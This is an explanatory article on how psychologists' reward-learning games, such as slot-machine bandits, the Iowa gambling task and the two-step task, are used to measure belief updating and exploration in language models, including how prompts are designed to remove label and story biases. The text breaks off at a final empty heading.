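# Instrumental learning tasks as tests of belief updating in language models

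## What is an instrumental learning task, and what counts as updating a belief in one?

An instrumental learning task is a short game in which a person, an animal or a computer program repeatedly chooses between actions and sees the reward or loss that follows. Nobody tells the player which action is best, so the player has to learn this from the results. Psychologists have long used such games to study how people revise their expectations after good and bad results. Since about 2023, researchers have rewritten some of the games as text and given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To infer how a model changes its estimates after new evidence, they fit the same simple equations to its choices that psychologists fit to human choices.

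The word "instrumental" comes from the study of animal learning. In instrumental conditioning, an animal learns that one of its actions leads to an outcome and changes its behaviour as a result. In the textbook example, retold in Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, a rat wandering about a cage happens to press a lever and gets a food pellet. After enough pellets, it presses the lever whenever it can. In Pavlovian conditioning, the animal instead learns to link a signal to an outcome. Pavlov's dog came to salivate at a bell that rang before its food, but the food arrived whatever the dog did. Niv, in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, describes Pavlovian conditioning as learning to predict events and instrumental conditioning as learning to select actions that make rewards more likely. Selecting good actions usually requires some prediction, so an equation that psychologists first wrote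 for Pavlovian experiments appears throughout the research on slot-machine games.

Instrumental learning is unrelated to the "instrumental goals" that AI safety researchers discuss. Those are goals, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, that a system pursues as a means to something else.

### A slot-machine game, trial by trial

The most common instrumental task for people is the bandit task, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe a simple version in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The player chooses between two machines that each pay either 1 or nothing. One pays with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The player does not know these probabilities, which never change. Each choice and its outcome make up a trial, and one complete game, called a run, has 1,000 trials.

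Suppose the left machine is the poor one. On the first trial the player has no information, picks left and happens to get 1. The player therefore picks left again on the second trial, and gets nothing. On the third trial the player tries the right machine, which pays 1. The right machine now looks slightly better, but the player has seen only three payoffs and must keep deciding whether to choose the machine that looks better or use a trial to learn more about the other. In the basic game only the chosen machine reveals its payoff, so a player who gets nothing from a good machine early on may never try it again.

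Researchers score players by regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option. Here each pull of the left machine adds 0.6 to regret.

### How a language model learns from a list

A language model can play the same kind of game in writing. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) gave one to Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, all paying either half a dollar or nothing, and set the goal of winning as much as possible in 96 visits. It then listed past results, in lines such as "Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars", and ended with a question about which of two machines to play next. The model answered with a letter. The experimenters' program drew a payoff for that machine, added the result to the list, and sent the model the updated prompt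 for the next visit.

The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed throughout a run. Without the list in its prompt, the model would be back where it was on its first visit. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this kind of change in a model's answers, which comes from the contents of its prompt and leaves its weights the same. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train the model further, which changes its weights.

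In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) argue that a model can't succeed at a bandit task just by recalling a task it knows from training. The argument seems right so long as the labels and their order carry no hint. A program decides which machine is the good one, so no text from before the game can reveal it, and a model that ignored the list of earlier results would do no better than chance. In other tasks, the examples in a prompt could simply remind the model of a task it already knows. Binz and Schulz cite experiments that point that way, in which models learned about as fast from misleading prompt templates as from good ones.

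### Prediction errors and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Most of the work on language models starts from the prediction error when calculating how far one payoff should move the player's estimate of a machine. The prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected. If a player expects 0.5 from a machine, the error is +0.5 when the machine pays 1 and −0.5 when it pays nothing.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built their 1972 model of Pavlovian conditioning on the idea that animals learn only from surprises. Part of the evidence was an effect called blocking. An animal that already expects food after a bell learns nothing about a light that comes on together with the bell, because the food, when it comes, is no surprise. In the form that Wilson and Collins use for slot machines, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is:

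V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

V is the player's estimate of what the chosen machine is worth, r is the payoff, and the part in brackets is the prediction error. The estimate moves by a fraction α of the prediction error, where α is the learning rate and lies between 0 and 1. The estimate for the unchosen machine does not change.

If both estimates in the game above start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, a payout of 1 from the left machine gives a prediction error of 0.5. The left machine's estimate rises by a fifth of that error, from 0.5 to 0.6. If the left machine then pays nothing, the error is −0.6 and the estimate drops by 0.12 to 0.48. This is just below the right machine's estimate, which is still 0.5, so a player who follows the higher estimate switches to the right machine.

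*Dialogues on prediction errors* (Niv and Schoenbaum, 2008) gives a more everyday example. Someone thinks an old Bordeaux has a 70% chance of being good, opens it, finds it delicious, and gives the next such bottle an 85% chance. The error was 30 points and the revision was 15, so the learning rate was one half. With a learning rate of 1, the drinker would have raised the estimate to 100%, and a single spoiled bottle would then have lowered it to zero.

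The learning rate therefore also determines how long past outcomes affect the estimate. At a rate of 0.2, the latest outcome makes up 20% of the estimate, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. At 0.9, the last two outcomes make up 99%. This rule applies the same rate to outcomes that are better than expected and to those that are worse, but many of the experiments on language models use a variant with a separate rate for each.

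### Counting instead

A statistician who knew that the machines' payoff chances never change would estimate each one by counting wins and losses, rather than by using a constant learning rate. With a uniform prior, which treats every payoff chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first pull, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2). Three wins and one loss give 4/6, or about 0.67.

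The table follows both methods through those four outcomes.

| Outcome | Estimate by counting | Share of the prediction error that counting applies | Rescorla-Wagner estimate, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| win | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| win | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.68 |
| win | 0.80 | 1/5 | 0.74 |
| loss | 0.67 | 1/6 | 0.60 |

Counting also moves the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, but the fraction shrinks as evidence builds up. For the fifth outcome it is 1/7, so a win would raise the estimate from 4/6 to 5/7 and a loss would lower it to 4/7. After a hundred outcomes, the fraction is 1/103. The order of outcomes doesn't affect the counting estimate, so a loss followed by three wins also gives 4/6. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, moving the loss to the front would change the final estimate from 0.60 to 0.69.

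Niv explains that updating from noisy samples with a decreasing learning rate eventually leads to the correct values, whereas with a constant rate the estimate keeps shifting after every payoff. But if a machine's chances change, a player whose learning rate has fallen over a thousand pulls will be much slower to notice than one with a constant rate. Bayesian methods also keep more information than simple rules do. According to *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter, simple rules hold a single best guess, while their Bayesian extensions hold a whole distribution over the possible values and so register uncertainty. For example, starting from a uniform prior, 39 wins and 19 losses give the same estimate as three wins and one loss, 0.67, but one more loss lowers the first estimate to 0.66 and the second to 0.57.

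Which method describes a given learner better is an empirical question. *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals*, a clinical trial, compares the Rescorla-Wagner rule with an approximately Bayesian learner whose learning rate changes from trial to trial, and cites earlier work in which the Bayesian learner predicted people's choices more accurately. Schubert and colleagues mention Bayesian models as an alternative for their kind of task but base their analysis on the Rescorla-Wagner family. A language model's learning rate is thus the value that makes one simple rule best match the model's choices. If the model is in effect counting, that value will be a sort of average of rates that fell during the run.

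### What "belief" means here

In this research, a belief is an estimate of what an option is worth, which researchers infer from choices rather than observe directly. Wilson and Collins class such values as hidden variables, quantities that a theory assumes and that an analyst computes by running the theory's equations over the record of choices and payoffs. A belief of this kind may differ from the probability that a language model would state if asked how often Machine B pays.

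Play that responds to payoffs and beats chance does not by itself show that the player has estimated anything. A player could simply stay with a machine after a win and leave it after a loss. *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* treats this "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy as a rule of thumb that involves no expectations or beliefs about payoff rates. In the game with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, a player who follows it is at the good machine on 80% of trials in the long run and earns 0.68 per trial, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random and 0.8 for always choosing the good machine.

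Psychologists face a version of this problem with people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that working memory and other processes can be mistaken for learning by prediction error, because the equations are flexible enough to fit them. The problem is worse with language models because the prompt contains the complete record of the game, so a model could tally the results afresh before each choice without carrying a running estimate from one choice to the next. Calling a language model a belief updater is therefore a fairly weak claim about its internal workings. It means that the model's choices shift with the evidence roughly as they would if an estimate were changing by the stated rule.

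### Why researchers want more than a score

Binz and Schulz started this line of work by proposing to treat GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, as "a participant in a psychological experiment". They did so partly because language models already outscored people on most tasks in the standard benchmarks, and the scores were becoming less informative. They also wanted to know how a model arrives at its answers, and psychologists design experiments to separate different ways of solving the same task.

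In their bandit experiment, the experimenters made the first four choices in each game for the player, who then made either one or six free choices. Trying the machine they know less about can help a player with six choices left, because there is time to use what they learn, but that information is useless when only one choice remains. People accordingly try the lesser-known machine more often in the longer games, a habit psychologists call directed exploration.

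GPT-3 scored better than the human players, with a mean regret of 2.72 against their 3.24. But the length of the game made no detectable difference to how often it tried the lesser-known machine. In the longer games, it began with lower regret than people but improved less, so the two were about level by the last choice. In the preprint of the same paper, Binz and Schulz (2022) reported that GPT-3 was strongly biased towards whichever option it had seen more often, even where there was no reason for it. They suspected this came partly from training on next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

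When Binz and Schulz reworded the task, GPT-3 still did better than people under eleven of twelve wordings, but its way of playing was less stable. When the story was about investment funds instead of a casino, and the options kept their original letter labels, GPT-3 leaned further towards the more familiar option in the longer games. Binz and Schulz left open whether a language model should count as one participant or many, given that it learned to imitate text by many people. GPT-3 is also a weak model by 2026 standards, and later systems may not share its habits.

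Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, credit Binz and Schulz's study with having "propelled the adoption of psychological frameworks" for testing language models. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, extended the approach to 35 models and seven experiments, and reported each model's score separately from how it played. In one experiment, the player earns money by pumping up an imaginary balloon but loses it all if the balloon bursts. Two closely related models from Meta, LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version, got the same score in this game with opposite attitudes to risk. On the bandit game that Binz and Schulz had used, six of the seven best-known models outscored people, almost all without exploring as people do.

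## Which psychology tasks have been given to language models, and what does each measure?

For CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the same seven psychology experiments to 35 language models. The models date from 2023 or earlier and range from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to open models with 7 billion parameters. The experiments yield ten measures of behavior but only six performance scores, because one experiment tests whether the player prefers money now or more money later, and neither answer is wrong.

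| Experiment | What the player does | What it measures | People | Best-known models of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn task | Judges which of two urns a ball came from | Weight on the prior odds; weight on the ball | Underweight both | Rely much more on the prior odds than on the ball |
| Horizon task | Chooses between two machines, once or six times, after four forced choices | Directed exploration; random exploration | Do both | High scores, little exploration |
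| Restless bandit | Chooses between two machines that swap payoffs, and rates its own confidence | Match between confidence and accuracy | Generally show some | Weaker than in people, even among good players |
| Four-pair learning task | Learns four two-machine games at once | Learning rate; optimism bias | Learn more from good surprises | High learning rates, strong optimism bias in almost all |
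| Two-step task | Picks a spaceship, then an alien to trade with | Planning as against habit | Mix the two | Plan at least as much as people, among closed models that could do the task |
| Delayed rewards | Chooses between money now and more later | Impatience | Prefer money sooner | Very mixed, with GPT-4 close to people |
| Balloon game | Pumps up a balloon that may burst | Risk-taking | Take risks in line with their habits outside the laboratory | Take no risks or always risk everything |

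Coda-Forno and colleagues scale every result so that random play gets 0 and the average person gets 1. A 1 on a behavioural measure therefore indicates typical human behaviour, which may not be the best way to play. GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached the human level on five of the six performance scores, but none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the ten behavioural measures.

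Across all 35 models, larger ones scored better and planned more in the two-step task. Models trained further on ratings of their answers were, on average, 11.7% closer to the human profile. Closed models took more risks than open ones, contrary to what Coda-Forno and colleagues expected. These comparisons are rough because companies often keep the size and training data of closed models secret, so CogBench used the best available estimates.

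### Exploration in the horizon task

The horizon task is the bandit game that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3. In some games, the forced choices show one machine three times and the other once, and these games measure directed exploration. In others, they show each machine twice, so neither is less familiar. If players still choose the machine with the lower average more often in longer games, their choices have become noisier, which psychologists call random exploration.

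People explore in both ways. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) pooled data from 1,392 players and found the two established effects again. Among the best-known models in CogBench, only LLaMA-2-70-chat explored at random more than people do. The others explored little in either way, despite their high scores.

A player can score well on this task with little exploration. In the sample game that Coda-Forno and colleagues print, machine J has paid 15 and 11 dollars and machine F has paid 37 and 28, so the player has little need to explore further. A high score could therefore reflect either a sensible decision to explore little or an inability to explore, and a harder game is needed to tell which.

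### Longer and harder bandits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used an easy game and a hard one. The easy game had two machines with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. The hard one had four machines whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, so that a poor machine could become the best one while the player was looking elsewhere. They compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with 45 people on the first game and 31 on the second, and fitted this choice rule to all of them:

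P(k) ∝ exp{β × [Q(k) + φ × S(k) + ρ × R(k)]}

P(k) is the probability of choosing machine k. Q is the player's estimate of its payoff, S is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R is 1 if the player chose the same machine last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means the player's choices are noisy, which is called random exploration. A positive φ means the player is drawn to machines it is unsure about, which is called directed exploration. ρ measures perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the payoff.

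In the easy game, models that did not reason before answering chose more randomly than people and generally showed less directed exploration. Reasoning made them more like people. On its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini showed more directed and less random exploration than the human average. These differences had little effect on the score, since the gap in regret between any two players was equivalent to about one bad choice.

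In the hard game, people had lower regret than every model and every standard bandit algorithm. Reasoning greatly reduced the models' regret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level. But the models' directed exploration stayed far below people's. For the basic Gemini and DeepSeek models, φ was negative even when the prompt told them to think out loud, so they tended to avoid the machines whose payoffs were most uncertain. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no systematic difference in either game.

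A model's result also depends on which equation is fitted to its choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a second equation, which measures how fast the noise in a player's choices fades with experience. o3-mini seemed to explore too little by this measure, settling too soon on an early leader. The second equation has no term for seeking out machines with uncertain payoffs, so it could easily miss the directed exploration that the first one detected.

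*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a task in which they chose between two planets 100 times, with 200 runs per setting. In one version, both planets yielded gold on 25% of visits. People split their choices about evenly between two such options, but the models strongly favored one. With the least random sampling, they made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet in 90% to 97% of runs, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of visits that yielded no gold. This didn't reduce their winnings, because both planets were equally likely to yield gold.

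The same rigidity helped the models when the chances of gold were 75% and 25%. At their better settings, they found gold on about 73 or 74 of every 100 visits, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet. They also benefited from nearly always starting with planet X, which was the better one here. The program accepted only a single character as an answer, and the lack of room for written reasoning may explain some of the rigidity.

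### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

A player who does badly at a bandit task may be collecting the wrong evidence or drawing the wrong conclusions from it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that separates the two. One of four buttons flashes red 90% of the time, and the other three flash red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked in each round and no reward for pressing, and then names the 90% button.

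Random guessing would succeed in 25% of games, and an ideal player would succeed in 67.8%. The 46 people who finished the experiment succeeded in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. To separate the loss from poor sampling from the loss from poor conclusions, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player gathered. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at sampling.

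Extended reasoning can have a large effect, as it did for the full version of GPT-5. Without it, the model pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% probability of being the right one, given its evidence. With extended reasoning, the figure was 80%.

This weakness in sampling differs from the reluctance to explore in the horizon task. In the button game, the ideal player always presses the available button that looks most likely to be the odd one, and the models erred by not pressing it. In the drifting bandit, they neglected the options they knew least about. Both problems can be called "poor exploration", but a model could have one without the other.

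Other experiments point to reasoning and training as ways to improve exploration. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), which used an open-ended game instead of a bandit, most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on bandits, either by having them imitate expert play or by rewarding good choices. Both methods improved their scores, and the reward-trained models did better on unfamiliar kinds of bandit. Size also matters. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) dropped its models with 8 billion weights because they explored too little.

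No published study appears to have given any of these tasks to a model released in the second half of 2026, so the exploration behavior of the newest models is unknown.

### Confidence in the restless bandit

In the restless bandit, one machine pays 60 dollars on average and the other 40, and these averages swap every 18 to 22 trials. The prompt tells the player that swaps happen, but not when. After each choice, the player rates how confident it is that the choice was the best one. The task is meant to measure meta-cognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. People played 400 trials, but Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the models only about 80 because some could not take a longer prompt.

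The score for each trial is 1 − (accuracy − confidence)². Accuracy is 1 if the player chose the better machine and 0 if it chose the worse one, and confidence is rescaled to run from the player's lowest rating to its highest. A confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.99 after a right choice and 0.19 after a wrong one.

Of the best-known models, all but GPT-4 and Claude 1 struggled to keep up with the swaps. The models that played well also showed some meta-cognition, though less than people. Across the 35 models, further training on ratings of answers was associated with higher meta-cognition.

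The link between playing well and judging oneself well may partly come from the formula, which can give a high value for accurate play alone. A player who is right on 90% of trials and almost always gives its top rating would average about 0.90, even with no idea which choices were mistakes. A player who is right half the time and always gives a rating in the middle of its range would get 0.75.

### Planning and habit in the two-step task

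The two-step task separates planning from habit. Each day, the player boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches that planet 70% of the time and otherwise lands on the other one. The player then trades with one of two aliens there and receives treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly.

Suppose the player boards the ship that usually goes to planet Y, lands on planet X by accident, and gets treasure. A player who learns by habit repeats what worked and boards the same ship again. A player who plans wants to return to planet X, so they take the other ship. Researchers therefore check whether a reward's effect on the next choice of ship depends on whether the last trip went as usual. They call habit "model-free" and planning "model-based", because the planner uses a mental model of where the ships go. People typically show a mixture of both.

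In CogBench's version of the task, planning and habit yield the same reward on average, so planning has to be measured from the pattern of choices. GPT-4 planned significantly more than people did. In a further test on five models, asking them to reason step by step raised the planning measure by 65% on average, and asking them to "take a step back" and state the relevant principles first raised it by 119%.

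There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, the CogBench prompt names each ship after its usual destination, so a model doesn't need to learn where the ships go. In the version for people, as described in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), the first choice is between two abstract symbols. Second, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites evidence that people plan less in this task when something else is taking up their working memory. A language model doesn't have this problem because the whole travel log is in its prompt. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no later two-step test of prompted models, so the results describe systems that are now about three years old.

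### The Iowa gambling task

Neuropsychologists devised the Iowa gambling task to detect poor decision-making in patients with damage to the front of the brain. The player draws cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. The payoffs that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Bench*, chose for their version are typical:

| Deck | Gain per card | Loss | Chance of loss | Average result per card |
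|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $260 | 50% | −$30 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | 10% | −$25 |
| C | $50 | $50 | 50% | +$25 |
| D | $50 | $200 | 10% | +$30 |

The Iowa Gambling Task measures whether a player learns to give up large immediate gains for a better total. Healthy people gradually move to decks C and D, which have smaller immediate gains but a better total.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people with five models over 80 rounds, using new wording and payoffs in case the models remembered the published task. All five models outscored people and found the good decks sooner. Decks C and D were equally good in this version, and people drew from them about equally in the last ten rounds. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred deck D, which had rarer penalties, while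 the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred deck C.

In a larger study, *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with DeepSeek-V3 and two models from the Chinese GLM family, using 48 simulated players per model in each condition. They replaced the deck letters with random strings and varied which string went with which deck. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students overall and about as much as the 48 most successful students. But the comparison excludes some conditions in which a GLM model repeated itself without adapting.

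Both Iowa studies found that models choose more consistently than people and react more strongly to the size of gains and losses than the average person does. Their conclusions about memory differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that models draw more on accumulated past outcomes than people do, while Zhang, Hou and colleagues concluded that people are better at integrating past experience. The groups used different models, payoffs and equations, any of which could explain the disagreement.

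The term "learning rate" also has more than one meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues report a higher "learning rate" for models, but in their equation the influence of old outcomes decays, and a higher value makes it decay more slowly. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a higher learning rate (α) makes old outcomes fade faster, so their result is not evidence that models have a high α.

### Reflection-Bench

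*Reflection-Bench* gave seven tasks to 16 models, including the early reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. It was designed to measure how well a model forms, revises and monitors beliefs about a changing environment. Besides doing the Iowa task, the model must predict the weather from a sensor, sort cards by a hidden rule, notice a sentence that doesn't belong, and recall whether a letter matches the one shown two steps before. The other two tasks are a bandit whose payoff probabilities reverse halfway through and a "meta-bandit" in which they reverse on a fixed schedule.

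In its version of the Iowa task, the player sees the result of each draw and then draws a second time, as if going back to choose again. Li, Wang and colleagues use this to test counterfactual thinking, or learning from what might have been. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 68.8 out of 100, followed by o1-preview at 66.6 and DeepSeek-R1 at 64.6. For five of the tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues simulated a million random players, and no model beat 95% of them on all five. The weather task was especially hard. Of the 44 combinations of model and prompting style, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning learned the sensor's meaning in both of its sessions.

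The averages leave out the meta-bandit because every model failed it. One option always gave a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped every two trials over 20 blocks. A player who noticed the pattern would soon stop making mistakes. Most models played win-stay, lose-shift. That strategy works in many bandit tasks, but here it loses the first trial after every swap, or half of all trials, which is no better than guessing.

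The card-sorting results in *Reflection-Bench* conflict with those of Li, Zhang and colleagues, who found that four of their five models beat people on a similar task. In *Reflection-Bench*, average accuracy was 80% under the first rule, 44% under the second and 26% under the third, as models kept going back to sorting by shape. Much of this conflict may come from when each study changed the rule. Li, Zhang and colleagues changed it only after eight correct answers in a row, so a player who hadn't worked out one rule never reached the next. *Reflection-Bench* changed it every 12 trials, regardless of performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in one study and had trouble with the later rules in the other, so results from a single version of a task are weak evidence that a model is flexible or rigid.

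### Classic conditioning procedures

Gambling games have reached language models much faster than the classic procedures of conditioning research. Three of those procedures bear closely on belief updating:

- **Blocking:** a signal that already predicts the food hinders learning about a second one. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, as *PALMS* (2026) explains, this happens because the two signals compete for a limited amount of associative strength.
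- **Extinction:** the food stops coming, and the response to the signal or the lever fades.
- **Outcome devaluation:** an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. If it goes on pressing, the pressing has become a habit.

The closest work on blocking and extinction studied much simpler systems than chatbots. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) derived exact predictions for both procedures in a simplified form of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the words in a text to one another, and then ran experiments on small networks of one or two layers. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) used language models, but had them learn pairs of items from the prompt and tracked how their internal representations of the items changed.

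An arXiv search found no study that gave blocking or extinction to a language model as a written task. It is unclear whether anyone has tried outcome devaluation. A blocking experiment would be particularly useful because it would test whether a model learns less from an outcome that another signal has already predicted. Most bandit tasks cannot test this because each machine pays out on its own. A blocking experiment should also be easy to write as a list of past events.

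## How are the tasks written so that a model must learn and cannot rely on prior knowledge?

Experimenters try to make the payoffs the only clue to the right answer, because the wording of the list of past events can let the model use prior knowledge. If the better slot machine is always called Machine A, a model biased toward the letter A will score well without learning anything from the payoffs. A learning rate fitted to its choices would then be a poor measure of how it learns.

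Prior knowledge can enter through the labels and order of the options, the story around the game, or the model's memory of the published experiment.

| Source of prior knowledge | Example | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and positions | The model likes the letter A, or whichever option comes first | Draw labels at random and shuffle their order | Look at choices made before any feedback, then swap the labels |
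| Cover story | In a farming story, grassland sounds more productive than desert | Use a story that gives no reason to prefer an option | Play the same game under a different story |
| Memory of the experiment | The model knows which decks lose money in the Iowa gambling task | Change the wording, labels and payoffs | Compare the textbook task with an invented one, and prompts that name the experiment with prompts that don't |

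### The casino prompt

Schubert and colleagues gave Claude 1.2 a casino game. The program drew new letters for the slot machines in each run, shuffled the order in which the question listed them, and drew a new value for every payoff. The sampling temperature was zero, so the model would give almost the same answer whenever it saw the same prompt. If the letters and their order had stayed the same, all 50 runs would probably have started with the same choice. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used the same remedy, randomly assigning names such as "slot machine G".

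Schubert and colleagues also excluded five letters, because Claude was drawn to I and U and avoided X, Y and Z. Drawing letters at random makes such a preference as likely to help the model as to hurt it, so the effect on the average score cancels out, but the preference can still distort the results of a single run. If Claude mildly prefers B and Machine B happens to be the poor one, Claude will keep playing B after losses. When the equation fitted to its choices has no term for letters, this will look like slow learning from losses. Schubert and colleagues fitted their learning rates run by run, so excluding the worst letters was a sensible precaution, though milder preferences among the other 21 may have remained.

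They describe using the random letters and the gambling story as "crucial" for models to score above chance on all their tasks. The story let them state what the machines paid and that the payoffs varied at random with different probabilities.

If a model learns when the task is told as a gambling story but not under other wordings, it may have misunderstood the game under those wordings, and the gambling story may simply explain it more clearly. People need clear instructions too, and psychologists often quiz them before an experiment starts. Researchers would not normally fit a learning rate to a participant who thought the machines paid out in a fixed order.

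But the casino story could also cause some of the behavior. Models are trained on a lot of text about gamblers, so a prompt about casinos may lead them to play the way gamblers do. Schubert and colleagues repeated their experiment with more machines, other payoffs and seven other models, but always in a casino. They also don't report scores for the wordings that failed. The learning rates they found may therefore not hold for a different story.

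Other evidence on cover stories is more reassuring, at least for scores and general patterns of play. In Binz and Schulz's experiment, GPT-3 rarely lost its lead over people when the game was reworded, though the rewording changed how it played. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 19 variants of the Iowa gambling task, including economic and medical stories, rescaled payoffs and different sampling temperatures. Its pattern of decisions stayed much the same, though they ran each variant only ten times.

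### How much labels can matter

*Semantic Bandits* measured the effect of labels by comparing helpful and misleading ones. Three options gave average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Some runs labeled them with random strings such as "f4tjo5", and others used words that implied a ranking, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The best option was called "Highest" in the helpful version, but in the misleading version it was called "Lowest" and the worst option was called "Highest".

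The results below are regret scores from a version in which each option's reward never changed, so a model could find the best option by trying each one once. A score of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model and story | Random strings | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, farming | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, farming | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
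| OLMo-3.1 32B, recommending clothes | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farming | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

It is reasonable to trust the word "Highest" on the first turn but a mistake never to try anything else, because a player who has seen only payoffs of 25 can't know that 25 is poor. Gemini mostly tried the alternatives, and its regret of 0.15 matched that of a standard bandit algorithm that doesn't use labels. But even Gemini's regret was 0.56 in the clothing story, where the misleading labels drew on knowledge of the world.

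The story in the prompt also mattered, at least for OLMo. With random strings as labels, its regret was 0.29 when the prompt described the game as a bandit problem and 0.47 when the prompt told a story about farming. Qwen and Gemini did about equally well with both descriptions. These figures come from ten runs per condition, so small differences mean little.

Prior knowledge also affects how models respond to payoff numbers. Models explored much more when the average payoffs were −25, −50 and −75 than when they were 75, 50 and 25, even though the gaps between the options were the same. They apparently treated a positive payoff as a sign that they had already found a good option.

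### Feedback in words

Feedback can be given in words instead of numbers. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) gave four small open models a slot-machine game in which the feedback said only whether the player had earned a token. In the two-machine version, machine 1 paid out 30% of the time and machine 2 paid out 65%. Each model played 500 runs of 25 choices. The worked examples in the prompt did include winning percentages.

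The better of the two machines was always number 2. Qwen3-4B chose it 89% of the time, while the other three models chose it 37%, 32% and 25% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The three low scores suggest that those models preferred machine 1 or gave answers that the program could not read as valid choices. Qwen3-4B's high score could also partly reflect a preference for number 2. With five machines, it chose the best one only 7% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Swapping the machines' numbers would have shown how much of each score came from learning.

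Lim and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B beat the standard bandit algorithms, but they seem to have compared scores from different games. Their random player found the best machine 31.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50% in a game with two machines, but about 32% on average across their games with two, three, four and five machines. Averaged over those games, Qwen3-4B scored 44.6%, below the 51.1% of Thompson sampling, one of the standard algorithms. *TextBandit* shows that a game can do without numerical payoffs, but it is poor evidence that any of these models learned from words.

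### Controls for labels and order

In their earlier experiment with planets X and Y, Wang and colleagues found that models almost always chose X first. The instructions always mentioned X before Y, so the cause could have been either the letter or its position.

The same team tried to separate the two in a later experiment. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2 a similar game in which the better planet changes during the run. In an order control, they switched between "E and V" and "V and E". In a label control, they replaced E and V with X and Y, or with W and L. For each version, they looked at the first choice, the learning curve, and each planet's share of choices over the last 50 trials.

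The models learned at similar rates and settled on the better planet in every version. Wang and colleagues kept E and V for the main experiment because those letters were the least sensitive to order. They give no figures for these controls, so it is hard to judge how large a bias they might have missed. E was the better planet at the start of every run, with an 80% chance of a gain, so a preference for E would have looked like fast early learning. The same preference would have hurt the model once V became better. Wang and colleagues left different stories and more extensive rewording for future work.

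### Hints of known strength

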